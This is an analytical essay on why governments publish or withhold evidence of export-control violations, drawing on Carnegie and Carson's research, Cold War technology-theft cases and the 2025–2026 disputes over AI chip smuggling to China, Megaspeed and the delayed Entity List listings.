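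Their solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives sensitive material to a few vetted staff, who compare it with other information and publish their conclusions without the details. The organisation has to be secure and seem impartial, or its conclusions will be no more credible than the government's own. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal persuaded the United States to hand over intelligence by adopting new procedures for protecting confidential material, and that intelligence helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) similarly describes intelligence sharing as risky for both the agencies that give intelligence and the inspectors who receive it, but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

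Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, using new data on intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In their book, they extended the test to war crimes, trade and foreign investment. They also surveyed the confidentiality practices of 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling sensitive information.

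The finding that governments share more is easier to believe than the finding about facilities. The IAEA began accepting member states' intelligence about one another in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. The Cold War had just ended, which, as Carnegie and Carson note elsewhere, made it much easier to assemble coalitions against violators. The agency also gained other powers during the decade. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of suspected facilities, and their effects are hard to separate because they all happened within a few years. The number also depends on how hard people are looking and whom they suspect.

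Carnegie and Carson accept that a state with good intelligence can choose which violators an organisation hears about. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, gives the example of American intelligence drawing the IAEA's scrutiny towards Iran and other countries that are not US allies, and away from allies such as Pakistan. The reviewer also asks what confidentiality systems cost and whether some designs work better than others. Leaks are another concern. One of Carnegie and Carson's interviewees, who worked at an international organisation, admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Carnegie and Carson reply, correctly, that an imperfect system still keeps the information from most governments, but that helps little if the main aim is to keep it from China.

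No international body like the IAEA checks where advanced AI chips go, so BIS has no such body to give its secrets to. Carnegie and Carson argue that a state without that option will usually withhold its evidence. American officials have instead made public claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot while withholding the proof, which Carnegie and Carson would expect to work badly.

### Why a government might make a claim without proof

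A small calculation helps to explain this. Suppose a government compares two expected values. One is the rise in the chance of useful action (a partner country raiding a broker, say) times the value of that action. The other is the rise in the chance of losing the source times the value of the source, plus any diplomatic cost. It discloses when the first is larger:

(rise in chance of action × value of action) > (rise in chance of losing the source × value of the source) + diplomatic cost

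The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any real case. The action is worth 100 and the source 200. Disclosing full proof raises the chance of action by 0.30 and the chance of losing the source by 0.20. Asserting the violation without proof raises the chance of action by 0.10 and the chance of losing the source by 0.03.

| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss of source | Balance | Balance with a diplomatic cost of 5 |
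|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 0.20 × 200 = 40 | −10 | −15 |
| Bare assertion | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.03 × 200 = 6 | +4 | −1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When there is no diplomatic harm to consider, the government does best by making the claim and withholding the proof. A claim without proof achieves only a third as much as one with full proof, but it exposes the source to less than a sixth of the risk. In this example the government has excellent evidence, and it withholds it because showing evidence that good would put the source at greater risk. Outsiders may still conclude that it has no evidence, since a government with weak evidence, or none, would make the same claim.

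The best choice depends on how much the source is worth. With the same probabilities and no diplomatic cost, full proof is best if the source is worth less than about 118, a bare assertion is best between 118 and 333, and silence is best above 333. Adding the diplomatic cost of 5 to both kinds of disclosure makes silence best above about 167, which shrinks the range for a bare assertion to 118–167. The fixed cost affects the bare assertion most because its expected benefit was small to begin with. If speaking anonymously cuts the diplomatic cost from 5 to 3, the assertion in the table is again slightly better than silence, at +1.

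Only the *rise* in each probability counts. Suppose a newspaper has already described the smuggling route and the smugglers have abandoned it. Publishing full proof might then add only 0.05 to the chance of losing the source. The expected loss would fall to 10, against a gain of 30, so the government should publish. An agency that stays silent about something the press has already exposed needs to explain what further harm it fears.

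The same arithmetic shows the appeal of Carnegie and Carson's confidential organisation. If showing it the full proof raised the chance of action by 0.20 and the chance of losing the source by only 0.05, the balance would be +10, better than any option in the table.

The calculation's main defect is that it treats each disclosure as if it were the only one. If officials make a series of unproved accusations and one turns out to be false, audiences will trust the next one less. It may then raise the chance of action by 0.05 instead of 0.10, which is no longer worth the risk to the source. The official making the claim benefits from it, while the loss of credibility affects later officials. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of full proof, such as allowing outsiders to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

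### When publicity encourages more violations

A government may also fear how publicity will change others' behaviour, even if its sources are safe. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) describes two ways that exposing violations can weaken rules, contrary to the common view that it strengthens them. In the pessimism mechanism, exposure can show that cheating is more common than people thought, so a state expects less disgrace if it cheats too. In the threat mechanism, exposure alerts a state to a particular danger, such as a neighbour's nuclear weapons programme, and the state breaks the rule to defend itself.

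In one formal model, state A may secretly break a rule. The enforcer, state E, can see whether it has, but state B can't. E then reveals or hides any violation. If E reveals it, A can return to compliance or accept punishment. B then decides whether to break the rule too. The model predicts that E will hide A's violation only if A won't back down and B would comply if it didn't know about the violation. In every other case E publishes, because exposure either makes A return to compliance or does no harm.

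Let *b* be B's own benefit from breaking the rule, *d* the extra security it gets by matching A, and *w* the value it places on one more state obeying. B breaks the rule when *b* > *w* if A has complied, and when *b* + *d* > *w* if A has not. Exposure therefore changes B's behaviour only when *w* lies between *b* and *b* + *d*, a range that exists only because of the threat, *d*. Carnegie and Carson assume that B's reward for obeying is the same however many others obey, so their equations don't really capture the pessimism mechanism, and support for it has to come from the archives.

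They tested the prediction on thirteen nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case, officials thought that the programme was hard to reverse and that other states might respond. By 1969 the United States had determined that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and that summer Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and other officials thought that governments further away would become less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. The worry about the treaty is good evidence for the pessimism mechanism.

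The cases that American officials made public fit as well. They doubted that Brazil would give way, but they also doubted that its nuclear programme would set off a regional race, so they did not hide it. They expected to be able to stop South Korea's weapons programme, and did so through threats, quiet talks with nuclear suppliers and authorised leaks to newspapers. South Korea suspended its formal programme in December 1976.

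All thirteen cases match the prediction, which is impressive, but Carnegie and Carson did the coding themselves and concede that the silence on Pakistan had more than one cause. They also left out Iran because the case was still open, and Yugoslavia because key American documents were still secret. They count private contacts with other governments as publicity, so a violation they call "publicised" may never have appeared in a newspaper.

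Pakistan also shows how hard it is to tell one motive for silence from another. In their work on source protection, Carnegie and Carson treat it as a case in which Washington withheld intelligence that would have helped other countries to act. The 2018 article treats it as a case in which Washington feared that others would follow Pakistan's example. Both explanations can be true, but an official with only the second motive could still have cited sources and methods, and nobody outside the government could have shown otherwise.

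Under the model, silence seems to be the better choice for chips. Washington can't retrieve Blackwells from Inner Mongolia, and a Chinese company that has so far avoided smuggled servers might buy some if it learned that DeepSeek had done so unpunished. Officials spoke anyway. One possible reason is that publicity could do little further harm. Carnegie and Carson note that it has no meaningful effect if everyone already assumes that cheating is common, and by 2026 the press had been reporting on chip smuggling for some time. Their model also requires the enforcer to present evidence when it exposes a violation, since a mere assertion can't change B's beliefs, but neither the February official nor Kratsios presented any.

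Hiding violations also does long-run harm. Once states know that the enforcer sometimes conceals cheating, they can't take its silence to mean that others are complying, and some may cheat because they suspect that others already have. The enforcer can't credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will have just as strong a reason to hide the next awkward case. Similarly, exporters who turn down suspicious chip orders need some confidence that the government will expose competitors who accept them.

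### Farewell and the CIA's public reports

During the Cold War the United States and its allies also tried to keep advanced technology from a rival, the Soviet Union, and learned through intelligence that some was getting through. In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security service, created a department called Directorate T, with an operating arm called Line X, to collect Western research (Oleson, 2024). A few American officials suspected the effort but could not document it until 1981, when French intelligence recruited Colonel Vladimir Vetrov and gave him the code name "Farewell". According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer.

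The documents astonished people who thought they understood the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* quotes a French official's remark that the West was financing two military budgets, its own and its adversary's. The official also noted that Soviet spies got much of their information from open sources. The documents would have made a powerful story in 1981, when the Reagan administration wanted its allies to tighten controls.

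The US government did not publish its evidence. Gus Weiss, who later wrote an account of the episode, proposed using the Soviet shopping list against the Soviets, and the CIA fed defective products and designs into the network. Executed Today's *1985* (2013) describes this as turning a network that Moscow trusted against its creators instead of breaking it up. Silence protected the deception as well as the source, since a deception works only while the target believes its information is good. GrogNews (2011) reports the claim that the Soviets never detected the programme. That is difficult to verify, because a Soviet service that did detect it might have kept quiet for its own reasons.

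Western governments gave up part of the secrecy in stages. The CIA's deputy director toured Europe to warn NATO governments about Line X. GrogNews reports that about 200 Soviet officers and sources were expelled or compromised as a result, and that Line X collapsed in Europe. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Expulsions on that scale must have suggested to Moscow that someone had talked, but governments did not have to identify the source.

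By then Vetrov was no longer producing anything. Soviet police had arrested him in February 1982 for a killing unrelated to his spying, and his treason came to light later. Executed Today dates his execution to 1985. The West therefore lost him as a source because of the killing, not a disclosure. But he was still alive during the expulsions, and a calculation that counted only the documents he could still provide would have given him no value.

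Meanwhile the CIA was telling the public about the Soviet effort without saying how it knew. In April 1982 it released an unclassified report, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which described the technologies Moscow wanted and the legal and illegal ways it got them. In September 1985 the government published an update with much more detail on how Soviet military industry drew up its requests, which agencies filled them, and which American companies and universities they targeted. Neither report identified Vetrov or the French operation. The CIA's journal published Weiss's account in 1996, fifteen years after the documents arrived and after French journalists had told much of the story.

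The reports show that scrubbing can work better than Carnegie and Carson's argument suggests. The CIA described a system and gave totals from thousands of acquisitions, which reveal much less than a single named deal would. Outsiders could not check the totals for the same reason, but the CIA wanted Congress, allied governments and exporters to take the problem seriously, not to punish a particular company. It is hard to say whether it succeeded, because controls were tightening anyway. The Customs Service had begun Operation Exodus, its campaign against illegal technology exports, in 1981, and Congress renewed the export control law two months before the 1985 report. Commerce could publish a similar report on chips, with estimated numbers and common smuggling routes, without discussing any individual developer.

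### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case involved specific companies, so general claims would not have been enough. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the controllers. The exporters told the Japanese government the machines were a simpler model.

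Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked on the deal for a Japanese trading company, reported it in a December 1985 letter to CoCom, the Paris committee that coordinated export controls among the United States and its allies. CoCom raised the matter privately with Tokyo. The trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted the company's denial. American officials kept pressing in private, with little effect until they had stronger evidence. The story reached the press in the spring of 1987, and Japanese police arrested Toshiba Machine employees soon afterwards.

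Source protection mattered less in Kumagai's case than in Vetrov's. Kumagai had taken part in the deal, was free in Japan, and was willing to tell his story in public. The contracts and shipping papers were in countries where the police could seize them. An official who accuses DeepSeek has neither advantage if the records are in China and the witness works there.

As a result, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan strengthened its export law. In 1988 a Japanese court convicted the subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, and two of its employees, though it suspended the prison sentences. The same year, the U.S. Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

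The government still withheld the navy's acoustic measurements, which might have proved American officials' claim that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and therefore harder to find. Sceptics pointed out that Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Anyone could check whether the companies had made the sale, but Congress had to take the Pentagon's word for how much damage it had done.

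## Diplomatic and commercial reasons for silence, and leaks

The Pentagon had a plausible reason to keep the navy's submarine recordings secret, since publishing them would have shown Moscow how well American sonar worked. But governments also keep quiet about export violations for reasons unrelated to protecting intelligence sources. They may be negotiating with the country whose companies broke the rules, hoping to sell it something, or embarrassed by how long they took to act. Officials seldom admit these motives. They can instead decline to comment on intelligence or an open investigation, so outsiders have to infer the motive from the circumstances.

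A government can also keep quiet by not acting. If officials judge a company a risk but Commerce doesn't add it to the Entity List, exporters go on selling to it without a public warning.

### Telling one motive from another

The information a government withholds is a clue to its reason for withholding it. An agency protecting a source can often publish its conclusion and hide only how it knows, as the CIA did in its reports on Soviet technology theft. Diplomats have reason to withhold the conclusion itself, because Beijing will resent an accusation with or without proof. An agency protecting its reputation will hide information that would not help smugglers, such as the date on which someone first warned it.

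Commercial motives are harder to spot. A government that hopes to sell chips to China has a reason to avoid publicity about chips smuggled there. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Nvidia had not sold one by the time Trump went to Beijing in May, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China*. Any new smuggling story would have helped congressional critics of those sales. That gives the administration a motive for silence, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

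To work out why a government is withholding a fact, it is usually more useful to ask what the suspect already knows than whether the fact is public, though either question can give the wrong answer. Withholding a public fact protects little unless official confirmation would help a smuggler. Confirmation can help because a company may know that it is under suspicion without knowing which of its shipments the government can trace.

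If officials who had seen the secret intelligence wanted to act publicly, source protection probably wasn't the obstacle, because they would know better than outsiders what a public step might expose. This inference is weaker when another agency owns the source. The Treasury, for example, loses nothing directly if the National Security Agency (NSA) loses an intercept. Officials who lost an internal argument also have a reason to exaggerate, once a scandal has broken, how hard they had pushed for action.

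A government that breaks its silence when the politics change, for example after a scandal, was probably protecting something other than its sources, because a scandal doesn't make an informant any safer. But scandals tend to come with leaks, which can destroy a source. Once newspapers have described an intercept, the government has less to protect and might speak for that reason alone.

### The listings that Commerce did not publish

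In June 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. According to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said the interagency committee for the Entity List had approved the companies but Commerce had not published the entries. Commerce issues the rule that adds a company to the list, so it can block a listing even if it loses the committee vote.

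Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade. Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap and said it used "many policy and enforcement tools".

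Source protection is a poor explanation for this silence. The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 had already accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and of trying to get chips through shell companies. The committee, which includes the State and Defense departments, then approved the listing knowing that Commerce would have to publish it. Approval needs only a majority and Reuters did not report the votes, so a department with a source to protect may have dissented. But in February 2026, after the approval, an administration official told Reuters what kind of chips DeepSeek had and roughly where they were, which was much more than an Entity List entry would have revealed. The government let an official make the accusation anonymously but did not publish it formally, which suggests that it was more worried about Beijing's reaction than about its sources.

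A bottleneck at Commerce probably lengthened a deliberate delay. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a bureau in which Kessler insists on being able to veto nearly every export licence. Several people said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word and has delayed even staff travel. A department run this way could delay a hundred listings without considering Beijing's reaction. It had added nobody, Chinese or otherwise, which fits a bottleneck slightly better than a policy of sparing Chinese companies. Still, Reuters' sources specifically described a fear of escalation, and Trump later gave the same reason in public for the delay over Megaspeed.

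### The case for restraint

China can hurt American industry by withholding rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and jet engines, as it did in the spring of 2025. *If you annoy Trump, he can annoy you back equally* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Lutnick's account of the London talks that June, after both countries had tightened export restrictions on each other. China agreed to approve magnet licences immediately, and the United States agreed to lift some restrictions, though not those on powerful AI chips.

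The dispute resumed at the end of September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and Trump threatened tariffs of 100%. The two sides then agreed to a truce, with China pausing its new controls for a year and the United States suspending its extension of the list. The New Republic's *Scott Bessent Reveals Trump's Infuriating China Trade Plan* quotes Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warning that Washington should expect China to retaliate whenever the United States took punitive action.

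If Feigenbaum is right, publishing more than 100 names at once could have cut off American factories' supply of magnets. Listing some of the companies would also have achieved little. Listing DeepSeek, for example, would have covered many more American goods and software, but its headquarters are in China, so sending it Blackwell chips without a licence was already illegal.

Critics think the administration gave up too much. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the gap showed trade policy "overshadowing" a national security tool. A year earlier, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP had made a broader version of this complaint in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They objected to using chip controls for bargaining and quoted the purposes that Congress had set for export controls. One of those purposes is to further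 American foreign policy, which gives Lutnick some grounds for weighing relations with Beijing. But the clause allows the government to *restrict* exports for that purpose, and reading it as a reason to leave dangerous exports alone is a stretch.

I think the best argument against the hold concerns little-known companies. One of Reuters' sources said that several of the unlisted firms had supplied Russian drones later recovered in Poland, and that listing such firms mattered more because American suppliers might not know what those firms did. Another said officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

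An exporter can guess why DeepSeek wants chips, but cannot guess that an obscure trading company will resell them. The hold on listings therefore did the most harm in the cases of obscure companies, where Beijing had the least prestige at stake. Commerce could have listed the drone suppliers and chip resellers in small batches and left DeepSeek for later, though Beijing might have retaliated over those listings too. A truce also has no obvious point at which to end the silence. Bessent expected the two countries to meet again after a year and agree to "another delay, another roll", and there will always be another round of talks that a listing could upset.

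### Megaspeed before the scandal

The Megaspeed case gives better evidence about motives because Cabinet members argued about it in public. After BIS agents interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang, in June 2025, the government could no longer hide its interest from the company by staying silent.

The *New York Times* made the suspicions public in October 2025. Four days later Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick about the report. Cotton (2025) described nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips are suspicious because a working data centre has little reason to leave them unused, but these had evidently not gone to China. Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the company. Commerce later said it had already been doing so for at least nine months.

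In December 2025 Megaspeed said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. BIS's silence was unhelpful whether or not its agents had found anything, because it either left an innocent company under suspicion or let Megaspeed use the bureau's name to clear itself.

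Axios reported, according to IBTimes UK, that White House and intelligence officials began privately urging Lutnick's team in autumn 2025 to act against the company. Axios's sources said that Lutnick held out because he feared a worse trade dispute with China, and that Kessler told other officials the decision was Lutnick's. If intelligence officials did want the company listed, that is strong evidence that the delay was not meant to protect sources, since the sources at risk were theirs. But the claim comes from anonymous people on one side of the dispute.

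### The classified memo

The government had a second secret about Megaspeed, which Kahawatungu's *Intel intercepts implicating Jensen Huang in affair sparked classified Rubio memo*, a reprint of a CNN story, traces to communications that American intelligence intercepted in spring 2026. The intercepts pointed to a personal relationship between Alice Huang and an American whose name the agencies had hidden ("masked"), as they normally do for Americans caught up in foreign surveillance. Officials asked for the name and learned it was Jensen Huang (no relation), then Nvidia's chief executive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote a memo for a few senior officials so that they would know about the relationship when they dealt with him. Axios's source said that Lutnick received the memo in May.

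News reports disagree about what the intelligence showed. NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo*, which relays the *New York Times*, dates the memo to 2025 and reports that intelligence officials had concluded that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, had recruited Alice Huang. CNN's sources said officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence for recruitment. Klippenstein (2026), in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax*, cites sources who say American intelligence never reached that conclusion, and accuses Rubio of exaggerating preliminary reports. All three accounts rely on unnamed sources. The Chinese embassy called the reports an unsubstantiated smear, and Alice Huang has not responded.

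Keeping the memo secret made sense because intercepts stop being useful once the target learns about them, and CNN reported that Alice Huang had been an important NSA target for months. But Commerce didn't need the memo to blacklist Megaspeed. It could cite the risk of diverted chips, as it eventually did, without mentioning any suspicion of spying. Some of CNN's sources thought attention to Huang's ties with Beijing had obscured the government's failure to stop the diversion.

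### November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life and Alice Huang's alleged intelligence ties. The same day, a reporter asked Attorney General Todd Blanche when his department had learned that she might be a Chinese intelligence asset. Blanche objected to the premise and said that neither he, the department nor the FBI director had reached any conclusion about "who she is or is not", according to Yeni Safak's *DOJ has yet to determine whether Alice Huang is a Chinese spy*. He confirmed that the FBI was looking into the matter. His answer does not clear her or contradict the memo, because intelligence analysts can judge that someone is probably a spy on much less evidence than a prosecutor would need.

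Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Commerce the next day. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Bessent and the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had negotiated alongside Lutnick in London, so on this account two of the three American negotiators thought the trade relationship could survive the listing. Bessent said this only after the scandal had made the delay embarrassing, but he said it on the record about colleagues who could have contradicted him.

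Senator Cantwell's letter to Lutnick of 15 November also cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. She accused Commerce of leaving that route open despite warnings, MeriTalk reported.

Trump then told reporters on 16 November that Lutnick "might've delayed" the listing because acting could have caused "a blow up with China". Townhall's *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026) quotes him as adding that he understood both sides. This is the closest any of the chip cases has come to public confirmation of a diplomatic reason for silence, but it isn't conclusive. Trump was defending Lutnick and did not claim to know that the delay had happened, and concern for relations with China is a more respectable motive than carelessness or a wish to please Nvidia.

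Evidence for a commercial motive is thinner. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, recounts a *New York Times* report that in August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce investigators who had declined to meet the company. He said Kessler had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak to them, and the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure, and a person familiar with the inquiry told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. A company's lawyer may properly approach investigators, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back when they take over a case. These events raise questions, but they don't show that Nvidia's sales influenced the decision.

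### What the joint statement confirmed and omitted

Commerce and Justice answered their critics with the joint statement on Megaspeed. RedState dates the statement 16 November, but the Justice Department's website dates it 17 November.

| Question | Joint statement | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| When did the inquiry begin? | 2024 | Associated Press had already reported 2024 |
| What did the June 2025 check find? | No answer | Megaspeed: no evidence of illicit transfers |
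| Did Nvidia stop selling? | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Chris McGuire: Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards |
| When did Justice take over? | After the check; no date | RedState: Justice later asked Commerce's agents to pause |
| Why was Megaspeed not on the Entity List? | No answer | Bessent: Commerce controlled the decision |
| Was Alice Huang a spy? | No answer | Blanche: no conclusion |
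| Which press reports were wrong? | No answer | Commerce separately denied one reported conversation |

The departments gave "inaccurate information" in the press as a reason for speaking, but they did not identify any errors, so readers could not tell which reports to discard. Commerce's one specific denial came from a spokesperson, who said Axios had falsely reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on 5 November.

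Commerce cites its enforcement record in its defence. According to the statement, the department started the inquiry. The Justice Department adds that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's, but gives no amounts. Nvidia's "no sell" decision, if it worked, also made a listing look less urgent. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, asked whether the decision covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the departments have not answered. Nvidia's refusal also doesn't bind other sellers, as a listing would.

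The departments had a good reason to withhold the inspectors' findings, which might be evidence at a trial. Explaining why Megaspeed had not been blacklisted seems much less likely to have harmed a prosecution, since the company already knew about the investigation and Bessent had already said on television that other departments wanted it blacklisted.

Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board had brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, describe the pressure in the preceding week, including a bill from the Republican senator Pete Ricketts that would have forced a decision within 30 days. The timing strongly suggests that politics had held the listing back. The leaks had already exposed the surveillance and Alice Huang was in China, out of the investigators' reach,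 so the government may have had less to lose by acting. That might explain why officials became willing to discuss her, but it doesn't explain the listing, which relied on the risk of diversion that Commerce had been examining since 2024.

### What a reader can infer from a leak

Most of what the public knows about the delay came from leaks. How to interpret a leak depends on whether the official's superiors secretly authorised it. In a forced confirmation, by contrast, the government makes a statement on the record because someone else has exposed the matter or is about to.

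An unauthorised leak suggests that somebody with access thought the information was worth risking their career for. It is decent evidence that a document or an argument exists, but weaker evidence that the document is right. It also matters who gains from the leak. The Megaspeed leaks mostly described Lutnick resisting what other officials wanted, so many of them probably came from those officials or people close to them. Several stories from the same faction corroborate one another less than independent accounts would. Bessent's interview and Trump's remarks are stronger evidence than another anonymous account, because both men spoke under their own names and Trump was defending Lutnick.

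An authorised leak shows what the people who approved it want the audience to believe, and they may leave out facts that point the other way. Readers can rarely be confident that a leak was authorised, though it is a sign of authorisation if the details all help one side and nobody in government objects to the release. In a divided administration, it may be unclear whose authorisation counts. If Klippenstein is right that Rubio gave the spy story to the press, a Cabinet secretary authorised a leak that embarrassed the president's friend. Klippenstein's own sources are anonymous, so his readers also have difficulty telling whether what he was told was an authorised leak.

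Of these, a forced confirmation is the most reliable about the facts it contains, but its omissions call for more caution. Nvidia and the Singaporean police could have contradicted the joint statement's dates, so the departments had good reason to get them right. The statement included the steps that made Commerce look active and left out the decision its critics were asking about. That gives reason to suspect embarrassment, but it doesn't prove that every leaked account of the decision was accurate.

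Officials can also stop talking after a forced confirmation. A week after the joint statement, a reporter asked Blanche about the status of the Megaspeed investigation. He replied, "I don't know what you're talking about," and said his department had hundreds of export investigations open at any time, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Justice Department investigate Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang?*.

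The government was more forthcoming when the information favoured Nvidia. Trump and Vice President JD Vance told the company's board that Jensen Huang posed no national security risk, and Trump said on television that an investigation had left Huang "exonerated". The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, states, however, that the Justice Department had not formally investigated him. Blanche had relied on the inquiries into Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, which had found no evidence that Huang knowingly sent sensitive technology to China. Blanche's conclusion could change as those inquiries continued.

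There is a fair argument for telling the board, since clearing someone exposes no source, and a man could have lost his job over suspicions that officials thought unfounded. But the officials were relying on the same open investigations that they declined to discuss with reporters, and the public learned the limits of the assurance only from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously.

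## Sharing intelligence with other governments

Governments also share information with one another that they withhold from the public, as officials did when they reassured Nvidia's board. They often have a better reason to do so, because the other government can act on the information. If American officials think a warehouse in Malaysia holds servers bound for China, Malaysian police can search it. A press release would give the owner time to empty the warehouse, and telling no one would let the servers be shipped on. Sharing privately also avoids a public accusation that Beijing would have to answer.

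The drawback is that outsiders can't see what the other government does with the information. In the Toshiba case, the Japanese government accepted the company's denial, and more than a year passed between the informant's letter and the first arrests.

### What a partner can do with a secret

Governments usually attach conditions to the intelligence they share. Under originator control, the agency that produced a piece of information decides who else may see it and how they may use it. If the NSA gave Singapore's police an intercepted message about a shipment, the police could not pass it to Malaysia or quote it to a judge unless the NSA agreed. American agencies impose the same condition on one another with a marking called ORCON. Agencies share more under this rule, since they would otherwise have to trust everyone their recipient trusts. But the rule can also prevent a government from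 using what it knows about a crime in court.

Judges do not always respect the condition. English judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told British ones about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary warned that Washington might share less in future. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, largely because an American judge had already published similar findings. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013, but an agency asked to help a foreign prosecution still has to consider that the police cannot make promises for the court.

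The two governments also need to trust each other. American officials may fear that someone in the partner government will warn the company, particularly where data centres are an important industry. The partner may fear that the information is wrong, and often can't question the source itself. American analysts had that problem with Curveball, an Iraqi informant handled by German intelligence.

Even accurate information may not prove a crime under the partner's law. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, 74 of which reached China. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) notes that Taiwanese law does not make unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime. The prosecutors instead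 alleged forgery and breach of trust, so they needed the false inspection records more than proof that the chips were in China.

Singapore's prosecutors are in a similar position. The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* describes how three men were charged in early 2025 with deceiving Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up. Because the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers, an order form with a false destination would help prove it, while an anonymous report of Nvidia chips in Shenzhen would mostly help police decide where to look.

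### Singapore and Megaspeed

Singapore gave its account of the Megaspeed case on 12 November 2026, the day Jensen Huang resigned. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 on suspicion of false declarations about server purchases, without a request from any foreign government. An anonymous tip-off prompted the police investigation into the servers in the three men's case, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025).

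BIS had opened its own inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. On 3 March 2025 K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, announced that his government had asked the United States and Malaysia for information about the three men's servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records that he also offered to support any American investigation if the servers contained controlled chips. BIS had an obvious opportunity to mention Megaspeed then, but the ministry says Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in the company on 24 June, when BIS carried out its check there. So for about four months, two friendly governments investigated the same company without sharing information about it. BIS may have feared a leak, or may not have known that Singapore was also looking at Megaspeed.

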